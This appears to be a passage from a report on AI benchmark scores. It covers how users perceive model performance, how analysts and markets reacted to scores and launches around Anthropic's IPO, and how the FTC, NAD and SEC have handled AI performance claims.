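Two other experiments support the reply that users soon find out. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse that was described in some rounds as AI-assisted. The students' expectations of their own performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. After use, they rated the "AI" mouse no better than the ordinary one, and they were no faster or more accurate with it. In interviews, though, most said they had noticed some help from the AI, using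 words such as "smoother" and "faster", and nobody suspected a trick. With only 28 students, the study could also have missed a small effect on the ratings.

Exaggeration can backfire. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked 260 people to plan a holiday with a chatbot that was secretly a person. Descriptions that people read beforehand compared the chatbot to characters such as a toddler or a shrewd executive. People who expected low competence rated the chatbot more highly afterwards than people who expected an expert. In a separate study, however, potential users were more interested in trying a chatbot that sounded competent. A seller who exaggerates may therefore attract more customers at first and lose more of them later.

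Psychologists call it assimilation when people see what they expected to see, as Kosch's puzzle solvers did, and contrast when people judge a product by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations, as in the holiday experiment. Nobody has established when each one occurs, but it may depend on how easily people can check the result. It is easy to see whether a mouse pointer reached its target or a holiday met the requirements, but much harder to say whether a joke or a job application could have been better. The speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues fit this explanation, since people adjusted their trust once they learned how often the model had been right.

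### Users who notice a difference

Many experienced users say that their own use of a model has contradicted its benchmark scores. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", or informally trying out a model on one's own tasks. Of these, 86% said they had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

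Nearly all the volunteers had technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI every day. They found the survey through social media, where people with strong opinions about AI are more likely to answer. Someone could answer yes after being surprised by just one model in several years, and a yes did not show whether the model had seemed better or worse than its scores. The respondents also knew the scores when they formed their opinion, so they may have been reacting partly to their expectations.

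Users who can rerun a benchmark have firmer grounds for complaint. For *When Models Meet Users* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues read 662 discussions about 38 models on Hugging Face, a website where people download AI models to run themselves. Only 12 dealt with benchmark results, and about half of those came from users who could not reproduce a published score. One user got 66.64% instead of the published 68.4%. A difference that small could come from the software used to run the benchmark, so it does not show that the developer exaggerated the score.

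Another user called a Qwen model a "grossly overfit mess", complaining that its maker had trained it for coding, mathematics and science at the expense of general knowledge. But such comments were rare. Users far more often asked for access to a model or help running it. The rarity of complaints does not mean that users trusted the scores, because those who could not run a model could not check its scores.

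Most customers never rerun a test, so they have to notice a difference in ordinary use, which can be difficult. In an online experiment reported in *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), participants used facial recognition software to search for matches to historical photographs. For each of eight searches, the software randomly used a model from 2017 or one from 2021, and participants had trouble noticing when it had changed.

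Better models may also please people only slightly more in everyday conversation. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on thousands of requests from a Chinese chatbot's users whose original answers had drawn negative reactions. Newer models tended to give more satisfying answers, but the correlation between release date and satisfaction was only 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85. Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers describe as a leading coding model, satisfied users less often than DeepSeek V4 Pro (44.5% against 49.7%).

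Those percentages are predictions, because no user saw the new answers. Hong and colleagues trained a model on past likes and dislikes to predict how a user would react, and its predictions matched real feedback 77% of the time. A release date is also only a rough guide to capability. Still, if a stronger model makes little difference to casual conversations, a customer can learn little from them about whether the model deserved its score.

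Companies can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem either. In 40,000 of the chatbot's conversations, the researchers found that users clicked the dislike button 65 times but repeated their question more than 10,000 times.

### What this means for rankings by vote

Morabito and colleagues extend their criticism to public leaderboards built on users' preferences. This criticism applies less to LM Arena than to most other user ratings. LM Arena's voters compare two anonymous models, so a model's reputation doesn't affect what they expect of it. Participants in the experiment, however, all saw a name and a set of scores before giving a rating.

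Anonymity works only if voters cannot recognise a model by its style. Suppose two models are equally good, but 10% of voters recognise one of them and always choose it, while the other 90% split evenly. The familiar model wins 55% of the votes. On a chess-style scale, that is a lead of about 35 points (400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45)), twice the 17-point gap that chance once produced between two identical copies of a model. Nobody has measured how many voters can recognise a model, so the effect could be close to zero. Any effect would add to the advantage that some developers have gained by testing many private variants.

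Even a perfectly blind vote hides disagreements between users. Itzhak and colleagues had language models play different kinds of user and compare two models' answers to the same coding problems. The simulated beginner preferred the first model's answers 3% of the time, and the advanced user 91%. If equal numbers of each voted, the first model would get 47% of the votes and the two would look nearly tied on a leaderboard, although each group had a clear favourite. Real users may disagree less than these simulated ones, but a buyer still needs to know what kinds of users voted.

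The warning about expectations applies most directly when people know which product they are rating, as in app store reviews and staff surveys. If a company tells employees that a new assistant is the best on the market and then asks how they like it, their answers will partly reflect that claim. The company can avoid this by showing staff unlabeled output from two assistants on the same documents and asking which they would rather use. For work with right and wrong answers, it should also count the mistakes, because people can prefer the better-written answer without noticing that it is wrong.

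## How investors use benchmark scores

Like customers, investors need to know whether a model does the work, but they also have to estimate how much customers will pay for it, what it costs to run and how soon a competitor will catch up. No benchmark measures these things. A score can still affect a company's valuation if analysts use it in a forecast or traders react to it.

### A score in an analyst's rating

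On 9 June 2026, five months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the data company PitchBook published *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis of the AI company's business. Rolfes gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for quality, a weighted average of five ratings.

| What Rolfes rated | Weight | Rating | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Durability of the competitive advantage | 20% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
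| Governance | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Independence in computing supply | 15% | 8.0 | 1.2 |

The case for the second rating relied partly on SWE-Bench Pro, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%. Rolfes called the test the one "most correlated with real-world coding performance" but cited no source for that correlation. The only sources cited were for the scores: a news article about Anthropic's launch and OpenAI's own launch post.

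Rolfes did not say how much the lead added to Anthropic's total, but it cannot have added much. If the rating for competitive advantage fell from 9.0 to 7.0, the total would fall only from 8.2 to 7.8. Even a rating of zero would leave the total at 6.4, well above OpenAI's 4.8.

Rolfes also wrote that Anthropic's advantage "is not the benchmark", and put the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months. Rolfes considered Claude Code the more durable advantage because customers have built it into the systems they use to test and release software. A weakness of this argument is that, by Rolfes's figures, Claude Code brought in $2.5 billion a year, only about 5% of Anthropic's $47 billion, although programmers also pay for Claude in other ways.

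### From the rating to a price

Rolfes does not use the quality rating to estimate what Anthropic is worth. Rolfes divided the company's $965 billion valuation by its 8.2 points, which gives $117.7 billion per point, but only to compare it with other companies. Multiplying that figure by the points earned from a benchmark lead would produce a large but meaningless number.

The estimate of value depends on free cash flow, the money left after operating costs, taxes and investment. Rolfes assumed that investors want a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. The published estimates match this formula:

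value in 2026 = free cash flow in 2030 × 1.03 / (0.12 − 0.03) / 1.12⁴

The first division converts all the later payments into a single sum in 2030, and the second converts that sum into its 2026 value. After both, each dollar of free cash flow in 2030 is worth about $7.30, so a valuation of $965 billion requires about $133 billion of free cash flow that year.

| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Estimated value in 2026 |
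|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | under 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Middle | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed to justify the valuation | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Optimistic | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1,150–1,650 billion |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for an AI company is mostly computing. A benchmark score does not measure gross margin, and a model can score higher simply by using more computing per answer.

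A score could still enter the calculation through the revenue forecast. Suppose an analyst is impressed by a ten-point lead and adds $10 billion to expected 2030 revenue. At the margins in the middle scenario, 30% to 35% of that becomes free cash flow, so the estimated value rises by $22 billion to $25 billion. The benchmark would not appear in the formula, so a reader would have trouble tracing its influence.

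There is no sign that Rolfes did this. The note lists developments that would change its recommendation, such as a gross margin below 35%, annual revenue above $65 billion or too much revenue from Anthropic's own shareholders, but no benchmark results.

### The same lead a month later

OpenAI's July audit found many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken, which leaves the size of Anthropic's lead uncertain. Opus 4.8's score corresponds to 506 of the 731 tasks. The engineers in the audit considered only 482 tasks sound, so at least 24 of the model's successes were on tasks they judged broken.

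The lead over GPT-5.5 was 78 tasks, far too many to be due to chance. But the audit found more than enough broken tasks to account for the whole lead, though they might account for none of it. Only both models' results on every task could show how much of the lead came from broken tasks.

Other tests ranked the companies differently. About a week after the PitchBook note, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index, and the revised index put OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.5 ahead of Anthropic's with Opus 4.8. A newer Anthropic model later led on the repaired test. Anthropic was probably among the leaders in coding in June, but a ten-point lead was too precise a claim.

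Customers may not have noticed a lead either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic went through a "rough patch" in practical quality relative to its rivals, and that people disliked three successive Opus models, including 4.8. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers weak for the company. The rough patch is one commentator's explanation for the weak growth, and he mentions others, such as seasonal demand. Still, the model with the large lead in June was apparently not the one many users wanted in the following months.

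Investors still paid more than Rolfes had expected. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which valued it at about $1.75 trillion, more than in Rolfes's optimistic scenario. By then the SWE-Bench Pro lead was five months old and the test had lost much of its credibility, so the lead probably contributed little to the price.

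### How an event study works

An analyst's report explains the analyst's reasoning, but economists have to try to infer the reasoning of investors across the market from share prices. They do this with an event study, which compares how a share price moved around a piece of news with how it would probably have moved without that news.

Suppose a company's share price normally rises by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. On the day the company launches a new model, the market rises by 1% and the share price by 3%. The difference between 3% and the expected 1.2% is the abnormal return, 1.8%. Researchers add up abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors can take time to react. They then average the totals over many launches, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

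The method measures the reaction to everything investors learned during the window. A launch usually brings benchmark scores, prices, claims about cost and a release date together, and early users soon add their opinions. An abnormal return of 1.8% could be due entirely to the scores, or good scores could have raised the share price by 3% while disappointment over the model's price lowered it by 1.2%. Averaging over more launches does not solve this, because most launches bring the same mixture.

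To isolate the effect of the scores, researchers would need to compare launches that differ in score but are otherwise alike. Only one of the three studies below attempts anything similar.

### Shares around 65 launches

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) examined 29 releases by leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by others. They measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

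Shares of the most exposed companies gained 1.7 percentage points more than those of the least exposed from the day of a leading developer's release to five trading days later. Adjusting for patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, reduced the difference to 0.9 points, which was significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had weaker effects.

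Some of the 1.7 points would probably have come without any release. When the researchers removed every week with a leading developer's release, the most exposed companies still gained 0.34 points a week more than the least exposed, about a fifth of the release effect. The gap also began to widen before the releases. Investors may have had early information, or the releases may have happened to come when these shares were already rising.

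The study's exposure measure reflects how much investors expect a company to benefit when people use more AI, not whether the company makes AI. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, while the chipmaker AMD was among the companies with negative exposure. The average for high-technology companies was close to zero. The study also shows that these expectations shift around major launches.

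The study by Borri and colleagues provides little evidence about how investors respond to scores, because it counted every release by a leading developer equally, whether the model had set a record or disappointed. The stronger reaction to leading developers' releases could mean that investors care about capability, but those developers are also better known and have more customers.

### Bonds, and a comparison by score

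*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) comes closest to testing whether scores matter, using US government bonds. A long-term bond's yield is the annual return a buyer can expect, and it partly reflects what investors think about future growth. If a new model changes those beliefs, yields should move.

The study covers 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Of these, 24 were closed models, which customers could use only through the developer or a partner. The other 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many releases were close together, so a single day could fall shortly after one and shortly before another. Björkegren therefore estimated the effects of all the releases together instead of assigning each day to one release.

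Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Across all 47 releases combined, yields barely changed.

Björkegren then divided the same releases by their ratings on LM Arena, and again by how far each model trailed the best one at the time. Neither division consistently explained how yields moved. If the bond market had been reacting mainly to how good a model was, yields should have moved differently after the releases with high ratings.

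This is evidence against a large effect of scores, but not a small one, because half of 47 releases is a small sample. The ratings also came from August 2025, so they were not always the ones investors saw at launch. They measure users' preferences rather than completed tasks. Investors could also have reacted before the window. For example, information about how much GPT-5 had improved had been leaking for months before its release.

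Björkegren cautions that open and closed releases may have coincided with different market conditions for reasons unrelated to AI. Bonds also reflect the prospects of the whole economy, so a score that mattered greatly to one company's shareholders might have no detectable effect on bonds.

### Two strong models, two different reactions

*The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Both scored close to the best models of their time. If scores alone drove share prices, shares in similar companies should have fallen after each launch.

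| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times. In 2025 the shares of Nvidia and other suppliers of computing fell most, whereas in 2026 the heaviest losses were at MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that compete directly with Moonshot.

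Taboga's explanation is price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Investors who believed these figures had reason to think that AI companies would need fewer Nvidia chips. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens, half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and used many tokens per answer, so investors had no reason to expect it to make demand for chips collapse.

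The timing also suggests that DeepSeek's benchmark scores did not cause the main fall in share prices. The company published R1 and its scores on 20 January, but the fall came a week later, after outside analyses and figures on the model's popularity had circulated.

The 35.1% fall in Zhipu's shares is the strongest hint that a ranking can matter to shareholders. Until Kimi K3 appeared, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 lost that lead but remained much cheaper and about five times as fast as Kimi K3. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops leading open-weight models, hardly moved, probably because it has large businesses besides AI.

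Taboga does not claim that the launches caused these losses. The figures are price changes, not adjusted for how the shares would have moved without the launches. Both periods fell in earnings season, when companies report their results, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chipmakers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Two launches are also too few for the effects of unrelated news to cancel out.

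### What a prospectus adds

A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a prospectus, which gives investors information that a launch page does not. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft on 1 June 2026, but the draft was confidential, so Rolfes had to work without it. Rolfes estimated Anthropic's gross margin from press reports that the company had spent 71 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. These figures give margins of 29% and 44%, the difference between the pessimistic and middle scenarios.

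The public filing followed on 26 October, and a later version added results for the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing. The $567 million operating loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. A model's benchmark scores could have risen throughout those months, so investors could not have relied on them to detect the change from profit to loss.

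Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue, and thinks it would have fallen further if traders had not already known about the company's difficulties.

A prospectus also has to warn investors about risks. Those in Anthropic's range from human extinction to the reputation of its chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, according to a count in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours.

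An investor who finds a performance figure in a prospectus should not assume that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has checked it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Companies can also impress investors with figures unrelated to benchmarks. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, put the potential market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion when it filed to go public in May 2026. That figure covers what all suppliers together might one day sell, so it is an even poorer guide to SpaceX's own revenue than a benchmark score is to how well a model will do a customer's work.

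Investors can also be missing important facts. After SpaceX went public, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that the IPO filing did not mention that xAI's co-founders had left, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). For a company whose value depends on future models, losing the people who build them could matter more than the latest model's score.

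### Who relies on scores most

Professional investors in a listed company can consider a benchmark score alongside revenue, profit margins and customer retention. They may still misjudge the score, as Rolfes probably did with SWE-Bench Pro, but the mistake does limited damage because the score is only one of many inputs.

Investors in private companies often have less information. Large investors can usually ask to see a company's accounts before they invest, but young companies may have few financial results to show. Shortly after the launch of Kimi K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking to go public at about $30 billion, with annual recurring revenue of $300 million, according to Taboga. That valuation is about 100 times revenue, whereas Rolfes put Anthropic's at 20.5 times. Almost all of Moonshot's value therefore depended on what it might earn later, and a strong benchmark result was one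 of the few public signs that it could compete.

Private investors don't always require revenue. Rolfes lists Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, at a valuation of $32 billion with none. Its backers were presumably betting on its founders and their research.

Retail investors, members of the public who buy shares for themselves, get the same prospectus as professionals but have less time and training to study it. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for them, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so retail investors could have bought as much as $16 billion of the shares.

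Many of these buyers had probably seen more headlines about Claude's abilities than pages of its maker's financial accounts. The experiments on how people read accuracy figures and charts suggest that some would have misunderstood the scores. But those experiments did not involve buying shares, and people who like a product may invest in its maker without looking at a benchmark.

Before Anthropic went public, traders could bet on it and on OpenAI without a prospectus by buying futures linked to the two companies on cryptocurrency exchanges. Around the launch of Kimi K3, the Anthropic futures fell by 1.8% and the OpenAI futures by 5.0%. Taboga warns that these prices may carry little information because few people trade in these markets.

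### Whether a score has cost investors money

None of these studies or filings shows that an investor lost money because of a benchmark score. Showing this would require evidence that a score was misleading, that investors relied on it, and that the price fell when they learned the truth, not just that it fell after a launch.

Zhipu's shareholders lost money, but nothing suggests that Kimi K3's scores were false. If the scores were accurate, they correctly showed that a rival had built a better model, and the shareholders lost money for that reason. In DeepSeek's case, investors who sold Nvidia because they expected demand for chips to fall were wrong, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. If anything misled them, it was the claim about DeepSeek's training cost, which outsiders later questioned, rather than its benchmark scores.

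The lack of evidence does not show that scores are harmless, because investors rarely publish their reasons and outsiders could hardly detect a score's effect on a revenue forecast. Rising prices can also hide poor reasons for investing. Someone who bought into Anthropic at $965 billion because of its lead on SWE-Bench Pro would still have made money by November.

The clearest test of whether investors react to benchmark scores would be a correction to a score that left the product unchanged. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro came close, because it changed what the scores meant without changing any model. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time. Anthropic's shares now trade every working day, so if another benchmark on which it leads proves faulty, economists could check whether its share price moves.

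## What law and reporting standards require of a performance claim

A company can break advertising law with a misleading claim even if nobody can show that the claim cost a customer or investor money. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, only has to show that the claim is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. So far, regulators have mostly pursued sellers whose AI did not work as described or did not exist, rather than developers whose accurate benchmark scores gave a false impression.

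### Which claims need evidence

The FTC's policy statement on substantiation (1984) explains that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. An objective claim is one that evidence could show to be true or false. A company that tests a claim only after advertising it has broken the rule even if the test supports the claim, although the FTC may then decide not to bring a case.

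The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company needs at least the evidence the advertisement mentions. A developer that advertises 80% on a benchmark must therefore have run that benchmark and got that result.

Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery. A guide to advertising law from the American advertisers' association (ANA, 2024) describes puffery as obvious exaggeration, boasting and other claims that can't be measured. The FTC (1983) generally leaves such claims alone because ordinary consumers don't take them seriously. But it refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in advertising for a television antenna, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

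The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent model in the world. The phrase sounds like a boast by itself, but a reader could take it as a summary of the test results in the table below it, where Astra came fourth on one index.

The table below applies these rules to some typical wordings. The answers are likely ones, since context can change them.

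| Wording | Likely treatment | Evidence the seller would need |
|---|---|---|
| "A brilliant new assistant" | Puffery | None |
| "80% on SWE-bench Verified" | Objective claim about a test | A run of the test with that result |
| "Better at coding than its rivals" | Objective comparison | Fair tests of the rivals, with a lead too large to be chance |
| "Repairs 80% of software faults" | Objective claim about customers' work | Results on faults like those customers have |

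The second and fourth wordings use the same number, but the fourth needs far more evidence. A developer can publish the second and leave readers to infer the fourth.

### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and for about a year charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

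Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put "academic" in its name. They tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and published all the results. Workado advertised the accuracy on academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, which means its error rate was 15 times the 1.7% that the advertisement implied.

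The FTC doesn't dispute that the model scored 98.3% on academic text, so this part of the case concerns an apparently valid score that Workado applied to the wrong kind of text. Workado also said that the detector had learned from blog posts and Wikipedia, which the FTC alleges was untrue. It named GPT-4, Claude and Bard among the systems whose writing the detector could identify, although the students had used only ChatGPT's writing. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

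The FTC also misreported the tool's performance. Its settlement announcement gave the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53%, and an official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But according to the complaint, 53.2% is the tool's recall, the share of AI-written texts it caught. A coin toss would also catch about half of those texts, but it would wrongly flag about half of the human-written texts too.

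The model probably made that second mistake much less often. If the test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, and the 74.5% and 53.2% came from the same test, the model classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would have missed nearly half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged only about one human text in 24. The complaint applies the coin comparison to a customer who only wants to know whether a detector would catch their own AI-written text, and the comparison is fairer for that use.

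### What Workado has to do now

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence for each claim. The 20-year order also requires the company to email its subscribers about the settlement and file compliance reports. It includes no fine, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

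The order also requires Workado to keep records of any test it relies on, including the test data, why those data suit the product's expected use, the steps taken to keep them out of the training data, and statistical analyses such as confusion matrices. An expert could use such records to detect both contamination and a mismatch between the test and the customer's work.

Customers won't see the records, however. The FTC's summary for public comment, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), said the company must post the evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. Neither the FTC's proposed *Decision and Order* (2025) nor the final version includes that requirement, though both still refer to a provision with a matching title. The required email tells subscribers that, according to the FTC, Workado had no proof of 98% accuracy, but it doesn't mention the 74.5% or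 53.2% figures.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The second also wanted Workado to publish its tools' performance on its website. The FTC declined both requests because it considered the order's existing terms sufficient. The order protects people from further unsupported claims by Workado but does little to help them judge a detector for themselves.

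### Rulings by the advertising industry

The advertising industry has its own tribunal, the National Advertising Division (NAD), run by the non-profit BBB National Programs. Its decisions don't have the force of law, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can cite them (Fleischaker, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, 2026). NAD opens about a fifth of its cases itself, partly to examine claims that consumers cannot evaluate (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Four of the cases it opened itself in 2025 concerned AI.

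In August 2026 the National Advertising Division (NAD) ruled on claims by SafelyYou, which sells an AI system for detecting falls in care homes. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) reports that the evidence supported "over 99% accuracy", but that NAD told the company to disclose that the figure came from a single study. NAD also accepted the claim of one false alarm per sensor every two years. This claim is more useful to a care home, which can learn little about false alarms from the accuracy figure when falls are rare. At that rate, a home with 100 sensors can expect about 50 false alarms a year.

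SafelyYou's evidence covered more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. But NAD still objected to the slogan "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". Caregivers had used the system's information to change how they looked after residents, and the studies did not separate the AI's effect from the caregivers', as Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains. NAD accepted a narrower claim, that the system reduced falls by 40% in the communities using it, even though it too contained the word "proven".

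NAD also told SafelyYou to stop advertising "industry-leading capabilities and reliability", because the company had no reliable comparison with competitors. NAD treated "industry-leading" as a claim to be better than rivals rather than as puffery.

Kami Vision claimed that its fall-detecting camera had "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". But even if a detector is 99% accurate, most of its alerts can still be false. *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) reports that Kami Vision withdrew the claim after the National Advertising Division (NAD) began its inquiry. NAD therefore never ruled on it, and people who had already bought the camera got no public finding on its accuracy.

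Dorel's claims survived a full NAD review. The company sells bassinets with AI that it says can tell whether a crying baby is hungry, sleepy or uncomfortable. According to a legal article on Mondaq, NAD in such cases examines the data used to train the model, its performance on new data, and whether it performs as well in the product on sale. Dorel showed that its AI distinguished between types of cry with about 92% accuracy and remained as accurate once built into the bassinet.

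The third step would often be a problem for general models, because developers don't always test the version that customers use, as happened with Meta's Llama 4.

### Microsoft's productivity figures

NAD's 2025 decision on Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, is the closest of these cases to the marketing of general AI models. Microsoft had advertised that 67% of users said they were more productive, rising to 70% and then 75% among those who had used Copilot longer. The figures came from a survey of 885 users at companies that had bought Copilot.

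The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) explains that the survey behind Microsoft's claim measured whether people felt more productive, but the claim's exact percentages and time periods made it sound like a measurement of productivity. The word "say" in the claim did not correct that impression. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. People can be wrong about whether they are more productive, as they were in METR's first trial.

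Microsoft argued that business customers could get more information from its sales staff, in a process that typically took about nine months. NAD replied that a later conversation cannot correct a misleading advertisement that first attracted the customer. It also found that the audience included managers without technical training. Microsoft disagreed with some of NAD's conclusions but agreed to follow its recommendations. Microsoft had already withdrawn several other numerical claims, including one that people wrote first drafts 43% faster, so NAD did not examine the evidence for them.

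NAD was more lenient about some omissions. It did not object when Microsoft's claims about summarising files left out limits on file length, such as 80,000 words for a summary, because the company's own data showed that users rarely exceeded them. By the same reasoning, a developer could leave out a test condition that made no difference to customers, but not one that greatly raised its score.

### False AI claims to investors

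The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases over "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating a company's use of AI. Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024) reports that two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed in March 2024 to pay a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges. Delphia had claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" (quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*). The SEC found that neither firm had the AI capabilities it advertised.

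In January 2025, the SEC turned to public companies and charged Presto Automation, formerly listed on Nasdaq, according to StoneTurn's *Next Generation Compliance*. Presto sold an AI system that took restaurant orders. State of AI's *AI-Washing Enforcement*, an online tracker, reports that people had to help the system far more often than the company led investors to believe. The settlement included no fine.

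The start-up GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors for a marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have a waiting list of customers. In a case from August 2026, the SEC alleges that the projections had no reasonable basis and that the waiting list did not exist. Without admitting the allegations, the founder agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and return $50,000 plus interest, subject to court approval.

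These cases all concerned simpler facts rather than benchmark scores, such as whether a company used AI as it claimed or had customers waiting. The SEC could check those facts without deciding what a test measures. The GenesisAI case is still relevant to scores because the SEC alleged negligence, not deliberate fraud. If a developer gave investors a misleading score, the SEC might therefore be able to act without proving intent, which outsiders can rarely prove.

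### Why accurate scores are hard to challenge

A literally true claim can still be illegal if it misleads. The FTC judges the overall impression of an advertisement and accepts that reasonable people may read only the headline, so accurate text further down may not correct a misleading headline. If reasonable readers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar rule for sales to consumers. Under Article 6, factually correct information can be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchase.

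Suppose a developer advertises "80% on SWE-bench Verified", and many reasonable buyers take this to mean that the model will fix 80% of the bugs in their own software. Under the FTC's rules, the developer would need evidence beyond the benchmark result to support that interpretation.

The difficulty is proving that buyers understand the score this way. The FTC can sometimes infer an implied meaning from the advertisement itself, but in other cases it needs evidence such as a survey. Someone who has never heard of SWE-bench may conclude only that the model is good at programming, which is true. The FTC also doesn't hold companies responsible for every misunderstanding, and gives the example of a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

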